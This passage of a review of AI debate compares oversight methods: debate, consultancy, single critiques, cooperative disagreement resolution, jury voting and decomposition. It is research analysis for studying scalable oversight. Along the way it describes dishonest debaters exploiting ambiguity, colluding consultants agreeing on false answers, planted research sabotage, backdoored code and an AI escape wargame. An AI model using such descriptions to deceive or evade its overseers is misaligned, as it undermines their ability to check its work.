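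Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer despite having seen all the evidence. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. In half of the 12 debates about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater exploited the ambiguity. A second debater can point out evidence a judge is missing, but in these debates the judge already had the evidence and reasoned about it incorrectly.

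Persuasiveness also mattered less than in the earlier study. Stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate when the judge could not see the text. When the judge saw everything, the debaters differed little in how persuasive they were or how accurate they made the judge.

Kenton and colleagues studied debaters that choose their sides by relabelling debates they had already run. They treated the debater defending the model's own answer as having chosen its side, while its opponent had to defend the other answer. They found that judges accepted wrong answers less often in this format than in open consultancy. The judges also rejected more right answers, perhaps because the opponent had to argue against the model's answer even when it was right. Kenton and colleagues suggest also testing a version in which both debaters may defend the same answer.

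### Later experiments with images

In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), pairs of small vision models debated questions about images before a judge that could read only text. They debated only when they disagreed, and each model defended its own answer. The baseline is each model's accuracy on those questions.

| Method | Molmo-O | Molmo-D | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2.5-VL |
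|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30.7% | 37.7% | 45.2% | 55.0% |
| Consultancy | 46.5% | 51.7% | 55.3% | 59.9% |
| Debate | 59.3% | 58.7% | 58.6% | 60.5% |

Debate's lead over consultancy shrinks from 12.8 points for the weakest model to 0.6 for the strongest. The larger gains probably come partly from the pairing, because when Molmo-O debates, the judge also hears a rival answer, usually from a better model. A developer who knew which model was best could consult it alone and do almost as well as with a debate. The judge was weaker than the debaters only because it could not see. It was a reasoning model with over four times as many parameters as they had.

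A 2026 follow-up to the digit experiment compared debate with consultancy, which the 2018 experiment had not done. It divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them. In consultancy, one program named what the image showed and chose all four cells. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four. The test used pictures of digits, clothing and other objects, each in an original and an altered version.

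When the judge was trained only on random cells, consultancy became less accurate as the program got better at choosing cells. The share of images the judge named correctly fell by 3 to 23 percentage points between random choice and perfect play. Debate remained about as accurate, and with perfect play it was 5 to 23 points more accurate than consultancy. But debate was never more than 3 points better than averaging the judge's verdicts over every possible set of four cells, which requires no debaters. The opponent mainly stopped the first program from using rare combinations of cells that fooled the judge.

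Debate's lead disappeared when the judge was instead trained on the cells that the programs chose and could see the first program's answer. On the original digits, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best version of debate 94.1%. This suggests that an opponent helps largely by protecting a judge whose weaknesses can be exploited. Human judges are probably more like the untrained judge, because training removes only some of their weaknesses and this judge's training relied on the correct answers. Averaging over random evidence also works much better for images than for texts, since a few random lines from a book seldom answer a question about it.

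### How much of the gain comes from finding evidence

A judge who can read the source does not need debaters to find the relevant passages. If debaters help mainly by finding those passages, the experiments with hidden texts provide little evidence about whether debate can help a judge follow difficult reasoning.

Several results suggest that quotations help the judge more than arguments do. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested the two separately. A GPT-4 Turbo judge did best when it saw only quotations, worse when it saw quotations and arguments, and worst when it saw only arguments. The arguments mostly helped the dishonest side. Kenton and colleagues inferred that the verified quotations, more than the arguments, may explain the judge's accuracy on these stories. Extra rounds did not help, which suggests that the judge already had what it needed after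 the opening statements. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, the excerpts improved accuracy but the arguments did not.

Finding evidence cannot fully explain debate's advantage, because consultants do it too. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, yet judges were less accurate with consultants than with debaters. In a debate, though, an opponent also chooses quotations. A neutral search tool that returned the best passages for each answer might therefore do as well as a debate, and would be a useful baseline.

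One reply is that real overseers cannot read everything either. Irving and colleagues gave the examples of a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky and the whole internet. In the human debates of 2023, the judge saw only 3.5% of the story, or about 1,000 characters, but this saved little effort because reading the whole story would have taken perhaps twenty minutes. With thousands of scientific papers, supervision might be possible only if two opposed debaters pick out the passages that matter.

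The reply is convincing for questions that a trusted source can settle. But an overseer with such a source can usually search it, even without time to read it all. The judges in the studies by Parrish and colleagues were in roughly that position, and they benefited from excerpts but not from arguments. The arguments were short, fixed texts, and the judges could not question the writers, so a more interactive debate might have helped them more.

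Much of what a model knows also comes from its training, and the model often cannot cite a source the judge could check. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater can invent a consistent story in which its answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues add that advanced AI systems will probably differ from their supervisors in reasoning ability as well as knowledge, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* repeats this reservation. Experiments in which the judge can see the whole answer but has trouble checking it, such as those by Elasky and colleagues, test the difference in reasoning ability more directly.

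## One critique compared with a full debate

When the judge can read everything the debaters can, an opponent can still help by pointing out faults the judge would have missed, though it has no hidden passages to quote. A critic can point out such faults in a single comment, so comparing one critique with a full debate shows how much the later speeches contribute.

### What early critics found and invented

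Saunders and colleagues trained a model to imitate critiques that people had written. They then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a set of summaries, either unaided or with eight of the model's critiques. People who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

Some of the extra flaws might have been false ones that people accepted from the model. To check, writers planted hard-to-spot flaws in some of the summaries. People found the planted flaws 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers also judged 71% of the flaws listed with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those listed without it. The critiques therefore helped people find more real flaws without making their lists noticeably less reliable.

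The model's critiques were still less helpful than human ones. It also sometimes detected that a summary was flawed but could not name the flaw. Saunders and colleagues used the model to choose the better of two summaries. Choices based on its own estimates of whether each summary had a flaw were better than choices based on people's ratings of its critiques. Larger models did not narrow the gap between the two methods.

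Saunders and colleagues also simulated a very short debate, with an answer, a critique and a verdict. The task was to tell an honest summary from a misleading one, and instead of a judge they used a score for how helpful each critique was. This worked less well than asking the model directly whether each summary was flawed, even when they used the best of many critiques. But no person judged these critiques, and quibbles may have scored higher than serious faults.

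Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques they would rate highly.

In one example, a function had to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked that the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT objected that a directory with a similar name would also pass, which a reader can confirm at once because "/safedir2" begins with "/safedir". In the same review, CriticGPT also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the user had never asked to write to them.

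CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than programmers paid to review the code, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but its critiques included nitpicks and nonexistent bugs more often than human ones did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments, found about as many problems as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

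McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critique listed a problem, people who read the critique marked the answer down substantially 24% of the time, compared with 6% for second raters who had no critique. The comparison exaggerates the critic's effect because the 24% covers only answers whose critiques listed a problem.

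Finding more bugs leads to better verdicts only if people can dismiss the bugs the critic invents. McAleese and colleagues tested verdicts directly by showing programmers two solutions to a hard problem, one correct and one incorrect. The programmers had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. The researchers had generated a great many solutions to find errors that would fool people, but only one critique per solution, and the critic could not spot the bugs.

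McAleese and colleagues warned that a single critique might be much weaker than debate or consultancy. They did not compare the methods.

### Critique, consultancy and debate on the same problems

Elasky and colleagues made that comparison with 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer counted as correct if it matched the correct grid exactly. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole answer.

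The study compared four arrangements, in which the judge saw the proposer's answer alone, the answer with the proposer's defence of it (open consultancy), the answer with one critique, or a full debate. The full debate began with the critique, followed by two rounds in which the proposer and critic spoke simultaneously. The critic could agree with the proposer.

The table shows how well each judge told correct answers from incorrect ones, measured by macro-F1. The scores come from *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post by the same researchers. The first model in each pair is the debater and the second is the judge.

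| Task and models | Solved alone | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Puzzles: Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles: Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
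| Code: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for Gemini, Opus and the larger Qwen pair, although the simpler judge prompt halved the gain for that Qwen pair. Debate made no significant difference for gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen pair. For those two pairs, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of at least about 3 to 5 points, so smaller gains are possible.

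Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong programs. In the larger Qwen pair, about 26% of the proposer's programs were wrong. The judge accepted roughly 60% of the wrong programs after consultancy but a third of them after debate. It rejected correct programs about equally often under both methods, in 3.5% and 3.4% of all cases.

The puzzle results help explain why hearing only the proposer can do harm. The proposer's defence made the Opus judge more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the judge saw only the answer, it rejected a correct grid on 21% of puzzles and accepted an incorrect one on 16%. When it also read the defence, mistaken rejections fell to 2.5%, but mistaken acceptances rose to 27.7%. In the full debate, mistaken rejections fell further, to 0.8%, and mistaken acceptances fell back to 18.5%.

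### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues concluded that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims instead of repeating them.

The next table gives the evidence for both conditions. The first three columns of figures show how often the judge or critic classified an answer correctly. The last column shows how often the judge's correct verdicts followed its own checking, such as tracing the program on a new input.

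| Models | Judge, answer only | Critic | Judge, one critique | Judge did its own checking: answer only / one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 78% | 89% | 89% | 94% / 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 91% | 91% | 78% / 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 63% | 78% | 80% | 98% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 83% | 80% | 82% | 67% / 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 75% | 76% | 77% | 61% / 25% |

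Two of the debates illustrate the difference in checking. In one, the program had to decide whether a tree with a given number of nodes could have branches whose sizes added up to a given total. With three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the program accepted any total from 3 upwards. When the larger Qwen pair's judge saw only the program, it retraced the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the smallest possible total. The judge then tried three nodes with a total of 3, found that the program wrongly accepted this, and rejected it.

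The gpt-oss judge responded differently to a sound objection. A program printed 4 for an input of zero, but the right output was 1. The critic correctly said the program failed on zero, though it misreported the output. The judge produced a table of checks that credited the program with a special rule for zero, which it did not contain, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The figures for checking are less certain than those for accuracy, because Claude Opus classified the reasoning in samples of the judges' verdicts and no person had yet verified how reliably it did so. The drop from 67% to 16% for gpt-oss is too large to be sampling error, but small differences between pairs mean little.

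The accuracy figures also suggest a simpler explanation than the one Elasky and colleagues gave. With one critique, every judge came within about two points of its critic's accuracy, as it would if it simply copied the critic. Copying would bring a large gain when the critic was much better than the judge, and little or none for gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair. The critic's advantage alone could therefore account for all five results. To find out whether checking matters, researchers would need a pair with a good critic and a judge that doesn't check, which none of the five pairs has.

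*When does debate help a weak judge* partly concedes the point, describing the judges' behaviour as probably "just rubber stamping". For its larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of answers of a given kind that it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. A judge that always copied the critic would have scored zero when the critic was wrong, so this one rejected some of the critic's mistakes. Part of the gap may also come from harder questions, which both models were more likely to get wrong.

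If the judge copies the critic instead of checking the critique, the developer is trusting the critic, and the judge doesn't protect against the critic's mistakes or lies. These critics had no reason to lie, because they were instructed to agree with correct answers.

A critic helps a stronger judge less. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the larger Qwen pair's judge with the model that wrote the answers and critiques, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the debate score barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's lead therefore shrank from 14 points to 3. When they also used the simpler prompt, the lead was 2 points and could have been chance.

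Elasky and colleagues had expected debate to help where the stronger model was better at checking an answer than at producing one, but this was true of every pair, including the two that gained nothing. They settled on the gap between critic and judge after seeing results from only five pairs, and they present it as a hypothesis. They recommend measuring this gap on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on a critic, which is sensible even if the hypothesis needs revision.

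### The mathematics results

*When does debate help a weak judge* added results for olympiad-style mathematics in June 2026, using 721 to 745 problems for each pair of models.

| Models | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

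Including these, debate improved on consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task. The post calls the remaining combinations "the other two", but its results show three: gpt-oss on code, and the smaller Qwen pair on both code and mathematics.

The mathematics gains are smaller when measured against judging the answer alone. Consultancy lowered every judge's score by 7 to 11 points, so a method could beat it just by lowering scores less. The gpt-oss judge did 6 points better with debate than with consultancy, but no better than when it read only the answer. The smaller Qwen pair's judge did 5 points worse with a full debate than with the answer alone. Only the larger Qwen pair gained from a critic, by 7 points with one critique and 5 with a full debate. On code and puzzles, the three pairs that gained did at least 14 points better with a critic than with the answer alone.

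The mathematics results also depend on grading only the final answer, which Elasky and colleagues had argued makes mathematics a poor test of debate. They described a trial debate in which the proposer gave the right number but did not justify the most important step, and the critic accepted that step without checking it. A judge who approved the solution would be graded as correct despite missing the gap.

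### When both answers are wrong

Debate did much worse in the earlier study by Elasky and Nakasako, in which two models each defended their own answer. The judge could approve both answers, one or neither.

The most striking result came from programming tasks, with GPT-5-mini models as the debaters and GPT-5-nano as the judge. When both answers were wrong, the judge reached the right verdict 11% of the time after debate and 62% of the time after consultancy, in which each model defended its own answer without seeing the other's argument. The judge accepted wrong answers 30% of the time when it saw only the answers, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate.

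Debate changed 21% of the judge's verdicts compared with showing the judge only the answers, and 76% of those changes made the verdict less accurate. Consultancy changed 4.6% of verdicts.

Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when a judge watches two confident speakers answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right. That inference is sound only when the researchers supply one correct answer and one incorrect one.

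A made-up example shows how far it can mislead. Suppose Alice and Bob each attempt 100 problems. Both are right on 50, only Alice is right on 10, only Bob is right on 10, and both are wrong on 30. Bob is right on 60% of all the problems, but on only 10 of the 40 that Alice gets wrong, or 25%. When Bob refutes Alice, a judge who is looking for a winner becomes more confident in Bob's answer, but the judge should become less confident, because if Alice got the problem wrong, Bob probably did too.

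This explanation is plausible but untested. Elasky and Nakasako also had preliminary evidence that judges tend to call both participants correct. That tendency would lead to the same mistakes even if judges never assumed that one side had to be right.

The ground truth is also in doubt. Elasky and colleagues later attributed the 90% figure to faulty tests and unclear instructions in the programming benchmark, BigCodeBench. For example, one task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including the first and last. January 1 to January 10 is ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge approved, so the test marked everyone wrong. A review of the whole benchmark flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks.

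Elasky and Nakasako had repaired some of these tasks before their experiment, so it is hard to know how many of the judge's supposed errors were real. Bad tests can't fully explain the result, because they applied equally to debate and consultancy. Debate made the judge more willing to approve answers, but we don't know how often those answers deserved approval. Repeating the experiment on the corrected tasks would help settle this.

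Having a critic assess one answer avoids the logical trap. If the proposer says that a program is correct and the critic says that it isn't, exactly one of them is right, so it makes sense for the judge to pick a winner. Both can still be wrong if the critic approves a bad answer. This happened on 7% to 20% of all problems in the five pairs above, and the judge then heard no objection.

Changing the format may not be enough, however. Elasky and Nakasako had also tested a single proposer with a critic. On puzzles from an earlier ARC set, the GPT-5 judge was right 72.6% of the time in that format and 78.0% in consultancy. When each speaker could choose the best of four drafts, debate did better, at 80.1% compared with 75.0% for consultancy. This fits the later finding that the quality of the critic matters, although the two studies scored the judges differently.

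### What the replies add

Elasky and colleagues found that removing the later speeches made no measurable difference. For the three pairs that gained from debate, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. Macro-F1 differed by about one point, and was sometimes higher with the single critique.

This is surprising because some critics made the kind of mistake that a reply should correct. In one puzzle, an Opus critic worked out the right rule but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and rejected the answer. The proposer quoted the row, and the critic repeated its claim. In a programming problem, a critic traced the code but left out a line that updated a counter. The proposer pointed out the missing line, and the critic repeated the same faulty trace.

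After a single critique, the three judges wrongly rejected a correct answer on at most 3.4% of problems, so even a perfect reply to every false objection could not have raised their accuracy by more than 3.4 percentage points. Most of their remaining errors came from accepting wrong answers, often because the critic had missed the flaw, and a rebuttal from the proposer cannot correct those.

The smaller Qwen pair had more errors for a reply to correct, since its critic objected to a correct program on 10.7% of problems. The later speeches led the judge to accept 104 programs it would otherwise have rejected and to reject 28 it would otherwise have accepted. Mistaken rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5% of all problems, but mistaken acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9%. The later speeches thus helped about as many bad programs as good ones, as one would expect if the judge could not tell a good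 defence from a bad one.

For a developer who needs only a verdict, a single critique is therefore better value than a full debate. For the larger Qwen pair, judging a program with one critique used about 31,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) and cost 2.1 cents. Consultancy cost 3.5 cents and a full debate 5.9 cents. For Gemini, the critique cost 13 cents per puzzle and the debate 49 cents. These figures exclude the cost of producing the original answer, which is the same for each method.

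A study of feedback on research papers also found no benefit from a more elaborate process, though it measured usefulness instead of correct verdicts. Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, asked researchers to rank three AI reports on their own economics meta-analyses, 44 in all. The researchers preferred a report that one model had written in a single pass to reports from two multi-agent debate tools, although one of those tools used about thirty times as many tokens. When Gemini ranked the reports instead, it put that tool's report first, so an experiment with only an AI judge would have reached the opposite conclusion.

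The evidence that a critic helps, and that replies add nothing, comes from a few experiments. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a critic and a judge from the same family. A commenter on their post pointed out that such models may share blind spots, which would make the critic miss the same errors as the judge. The researchers thought this likely and planned to test pairs from different families.

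The critics could also agree with the proposer, which probably kept false objections rare. If critics and proposers had opposed rewards, critics might raise many more false objections for the proposer to correct in a reply.

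## Debate compared with decomposition, cooperation and voting

A critic that is free to agree with the proposer is partly cooperating with it. In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues extended this cooperation in a protocol called disagreement resolution, in which two models look for the answer together and either may adopt the other's answer. They borrowed the idea from human mediation, where a mediator helps two parties settle a dispute instead of ruling on it.

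### Cooperation

Disagreement resolution has five steps.

1. Two consultants answer a multiple-choice question separately and give their reasons. The protocol continues only if they disagree.
2. Each consultant reads the other's reasons, lists every point of conflict and decides who has the stronger argument on each. The aim is to find the crux, the premise or step that the disagreement depends on.
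3. Each consultant keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasons and states its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree or have had five turns.
5. The judge reads their final positions and gives an answer. It may overrule an answer they agree on.

One question asked for the intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, but the only way it could make 24 was 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. In a debate, GPT-4o had to keep defending its answer for five rounds, whereas in disagreement resolution it could concede as soon as it saw a complete solution. The judge reached the right answer with both methods.

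Jiang and colleagues tested the protocol on 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of the two consultants had answered correctly. The judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, were much weaker than the consultants. The score is the percentage of questions on which the judge's final answer was right.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
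| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the better consultant | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of consultants, judge and question set. Eight of those ten wins were statistically significant, but neither of debate's two wins was.

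Debate did very badly. One of the two answers was always right, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Judges also did better after reading two consultants who never saw each other's work than after reading a debate. Part of the reason may be that the debaters were weak. Each wrote a single draft of at most 150 words per turn, whereas in the 2024 experiments that favoured debate, each argument was the most persuasive of 16 drafts.

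On average, disagreement resolution did slightly worse than always accepting the better consultant, so its score could just reflect the weaker model deferring to the stronger one. Jiang and colleagues checked this by removing questions until each consultant was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution then beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations, averaging about 59% against debate's 42%. The discussion clearly helped on two of the question sets, where disagreement resolution scored 60% to 77%. On the hardest set, Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 34% to 52%, no better than accepting either consultant's first answer.

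The judge contributed very little. The consultants agreed on 607 of 619 questions, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted their answer on 605 of those. When they agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge almost never noticed. This also explains why a better judge changed the comparison, since a capable judge can use two opposing arguments but has little to do once the consultants agree. With GPT-4o and Claude as consultants, disagreement resolution led debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but trailed by 3.7 and 2.8 points for stronger ones.

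The consultants' stated confidence would not have helped the judge spot wrong answers either. Jiang and colleagues converted high, medium and low confidence to 75%, 50% and 25%. The consultants' Brier scores were about 0.1 when they chose the right answer and about 0.5 when they chose the wrong one. A consultant that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 and 0.56, so the models were evidently almost as confident when they were wrong, although Jiang and colleagues interpret the scores as good calibration on right answers and poor calibration on wrong ones. Across all its choices, each model averaged between 0.24 and 0.27, about what it would have scored by always reporting 50%. Jiang and colleagues also prove that disagreement resolution beats debate for a sufficiently weak judge, but their bound is better than a coin toss only if the consultants' Brier scores are below about 0.06.

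Disagreement resolution is more vulnerable to a dishonest model than debate is. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason reliably, and they describe debate as similarly vulnerable. But in debate, an honest model gains by exposing its opponent's lie, whereas in disagreement resolution it gains nothing by holding out, and a dishonest partner can refuse to concede. Even with a partner that was trying to help, GPT-4o switched to the other consultant's answer in 86% of its recorded choices, and 36% of its choices were switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Two dishonest consultants could agree on a false answer immediately, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement, whereas a debater would.

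Jiang and colleagues varied how agreeable and how persuasive a consultant was, and accuracy on one question set stayed between 67% and 71%. Neither variation required a consultant to defend an answer it believed was false, so the experiments don't show whether dishonesty affects accuracy.

### Voting and group discussion

When two models disagree, at least one must be wrong, so a supervisor can treat the disagreement as a warning. In a vote, several models judge an answer separately and the majority verdict stands. Voting preserves the warning because the size of the majority indicates how far to trust the verdict.

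Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested votes among small language models with at most 14 billion parameters. Each model read a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-model juries drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time, a gain of 0.06 percentage points, which is smaller than the margin of error.

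If three judges were each right 89.5% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority verdict would be right about 97% of the time. The actual juries gained almost nothing because their members made mostly the same mistakes. Statisticians describe such errors as correlated. Suppose each of *n* judges is wrong with probability *p*, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *c*. The variance of the share of judges who are wrong is then

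*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)*c*].

With three judges and no correlation, the variance of their average vote is a third of a single judge's. If the correlation *c* is 1, all three are right or wrong together, and the second and third votes add nothing. A panel of *n* judges is equivalent to about *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*c*] independent judges, so three judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.5.

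Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the formula above, an average correlation of 0.39 is enough to produce that result. Reweighting the judges cannot fix this, because the missing information is not in any of the votes. Human juries can also share errors, though not necessarily the same ones as models.

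Laddha and colleagues also let the judges discuss their verdicts. Three models judged a solution separately, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds, stopping if they all agreed. If they never did, the majority decided. In all seven groups, the final verdicts were 0.69 to 3.29 points less accurate than those of the group's strongest member working alone.

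The largest loss came from a group that combined Qwen3-4B with two weaker models, and an ordinary vote might also have fallen below Qwen3-4B's own accuracy. Groups of identical models are a cleaner test. Three copies of Qwen3-4B, set to different levels of randomness, were right 87.04% of the time after discussion, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone. In 35% to 40% of the cases where the copies disagreed at first, wrong arguments persuaded a copy that had been right.

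The procedure is a form of group discussion, though Laddha and colleagues call it debate. The models also had the reference answer, so their task was more like marking an exam than supervising a more capable system. The study is good evidence that discussion can spread errors among small models, but weak evidence about debate before a judge.

Other experiments found that agreement after a discussion is less trustworthy than it looks. In *Who Convinced Whom* (2026), discussion among three models improved little on a vote over their initial answers, and it made the models more likely to agree unanimously on a wrong answer. After twelve rounds of discussion, the three models were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each model reconsidered its answer alone for the same number of rounds.

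*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round of discussion among judges is enough to erase the disagreement that a supervisor could have used as a warning. Before discussion, the panel was right on only 65.3% of the items where one vote could have changed the outcome, so a narrow vote was a good reason to check further. After discussion, the votes were no longer narrow even though the questions were just as hard.

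*Minority Sentinel* (2026) notes that a majority vote after a discussion can override a minority with the right answer, and that adding a model to review the vote may not help, because it tends to share the voting models' blind spots. Debate has the same problem if the debaters and the judge are similar models, but each debater has a reason to keep disagreeing with the other, so the judge at least sees any objection that a debater can find.

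### Decomposition

Decomposition divides a hard check into narrower ones and combines the results. Unlike debate, it does not depend on an opponent that can locate the flaw, but checking many places at once takes more work.

Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, compared debate with decomposition on research code. Their benchmark uses nine existing AI safety research projects, and a reviewer sees either a project's genuine code or a version with a subtle flaw planted in it. People are poor at telling the two apart. Debate brought little or no improvement over a lone judge. The researchers then ran many agents in parallel, each looking for one specific kind of flaw. This method scored about 0.09 AUROC higher than the lone judge, though the difference was within the noise.

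AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a reviewer's suspicion scores separate flawed projects from sound ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed project has a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With ten flawed and ten sound projects there are 100 such pairs, so a gain of 0.09 means ranking nine more pairs correctly.

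A gain of that size can easily arise by chance in a small test. With nine flawed and nine sound projects and a true AUROC of 0.7, for example, the standard error would be about 0.13. Scoring both methods on the same projects makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a reliable result would still need more projects.

Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on where the reviewer sets the threshold between suspicious and acceptable. A developer who uses narrow checks has to set that threshold, and false alarms add up across the checks. If each of 20 agents wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of sound projects, and their errors are independent, at least one will report a flaw in 64% of sound projects. Someone then has to review the reports, which is the original problem of judging a critique. Many agents also use more computation than one judge, so a fair test would give the single judge the same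 amount.

These results are early, and the work is continuing. The project also covers debates in which one debater tries to prevent detection, the case opposed rewards are meant to handle. So far, the experiment gives no reason to prefer debate for finding planted flaws, and only a tentative reason to prefer narrow checks.

### Why success rates in different games do not rank methods

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen model becomes stronger than its overseer. They measured the gap with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the other model's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

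1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance. If it is 400 points behind, its chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Each model has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Engels and colleagues also rated each model's play in each role of four games. They assume a model's rating in a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises with its general rating, and levels off when further ability no longer helps. A 400-point gap in general ratings can therefore become a larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

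| Game | How the overseer wins | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | As the judge, it picks the right side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one secret enemy among them in time | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | It detects a hidden fault that the other model put in a program, or the other model fails to make a working one | 10.0% |
| Wargames | It stops the other model from escaping in a story set at a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

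The percentages are predictions from the fitted ratings. They allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each have a 64% chance of both succeeding. For each game, Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance of success.

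The trends within each game are more informative than the totals. In debate, judges with higher general ratings did better, while debaters with higher ratings did not. Engels and colleagues expected the second result because the debaters work against each other. They consider the pattern promising because it suggests that a good judge could cope with very persuasive debaters. However, the pattern appeared on only three of four question sets, each with only 20 questions, and the study assumed that the debaters would not collude. In Backdoor Code, stronger models gained more as attackers than as overseers, but only because they produced working faults more often; those faults were no harder to detect.

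Debate leads the table mostly because of how the games count a win. Engels and colleagues point out that a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, while random players almost never win the other three games. Debate's 51.7% success rate is therefore only 1.7 points better than guessing, or about 3% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The villagers' 13.5% may well reflect more skill.

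Subtracting the effect of guessing would still not produce a ranking of oversight methods, because the overseers did different tasks, such as choosing between two answers to a trivia question or finding a hidden fault in a program. To learn whether debate finds such faults better than code review does, researchers would have to use both methods on the same programs, with the same models as overseer and attacker.

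## Debate as a source of training rewards

A judge's mistake does little harm when a developer uses the verdict once, but training on the judge's verdicts can make the mistake more common. If one kind of wrong answer reliably fools the judge, the model will learn to produce more of it.

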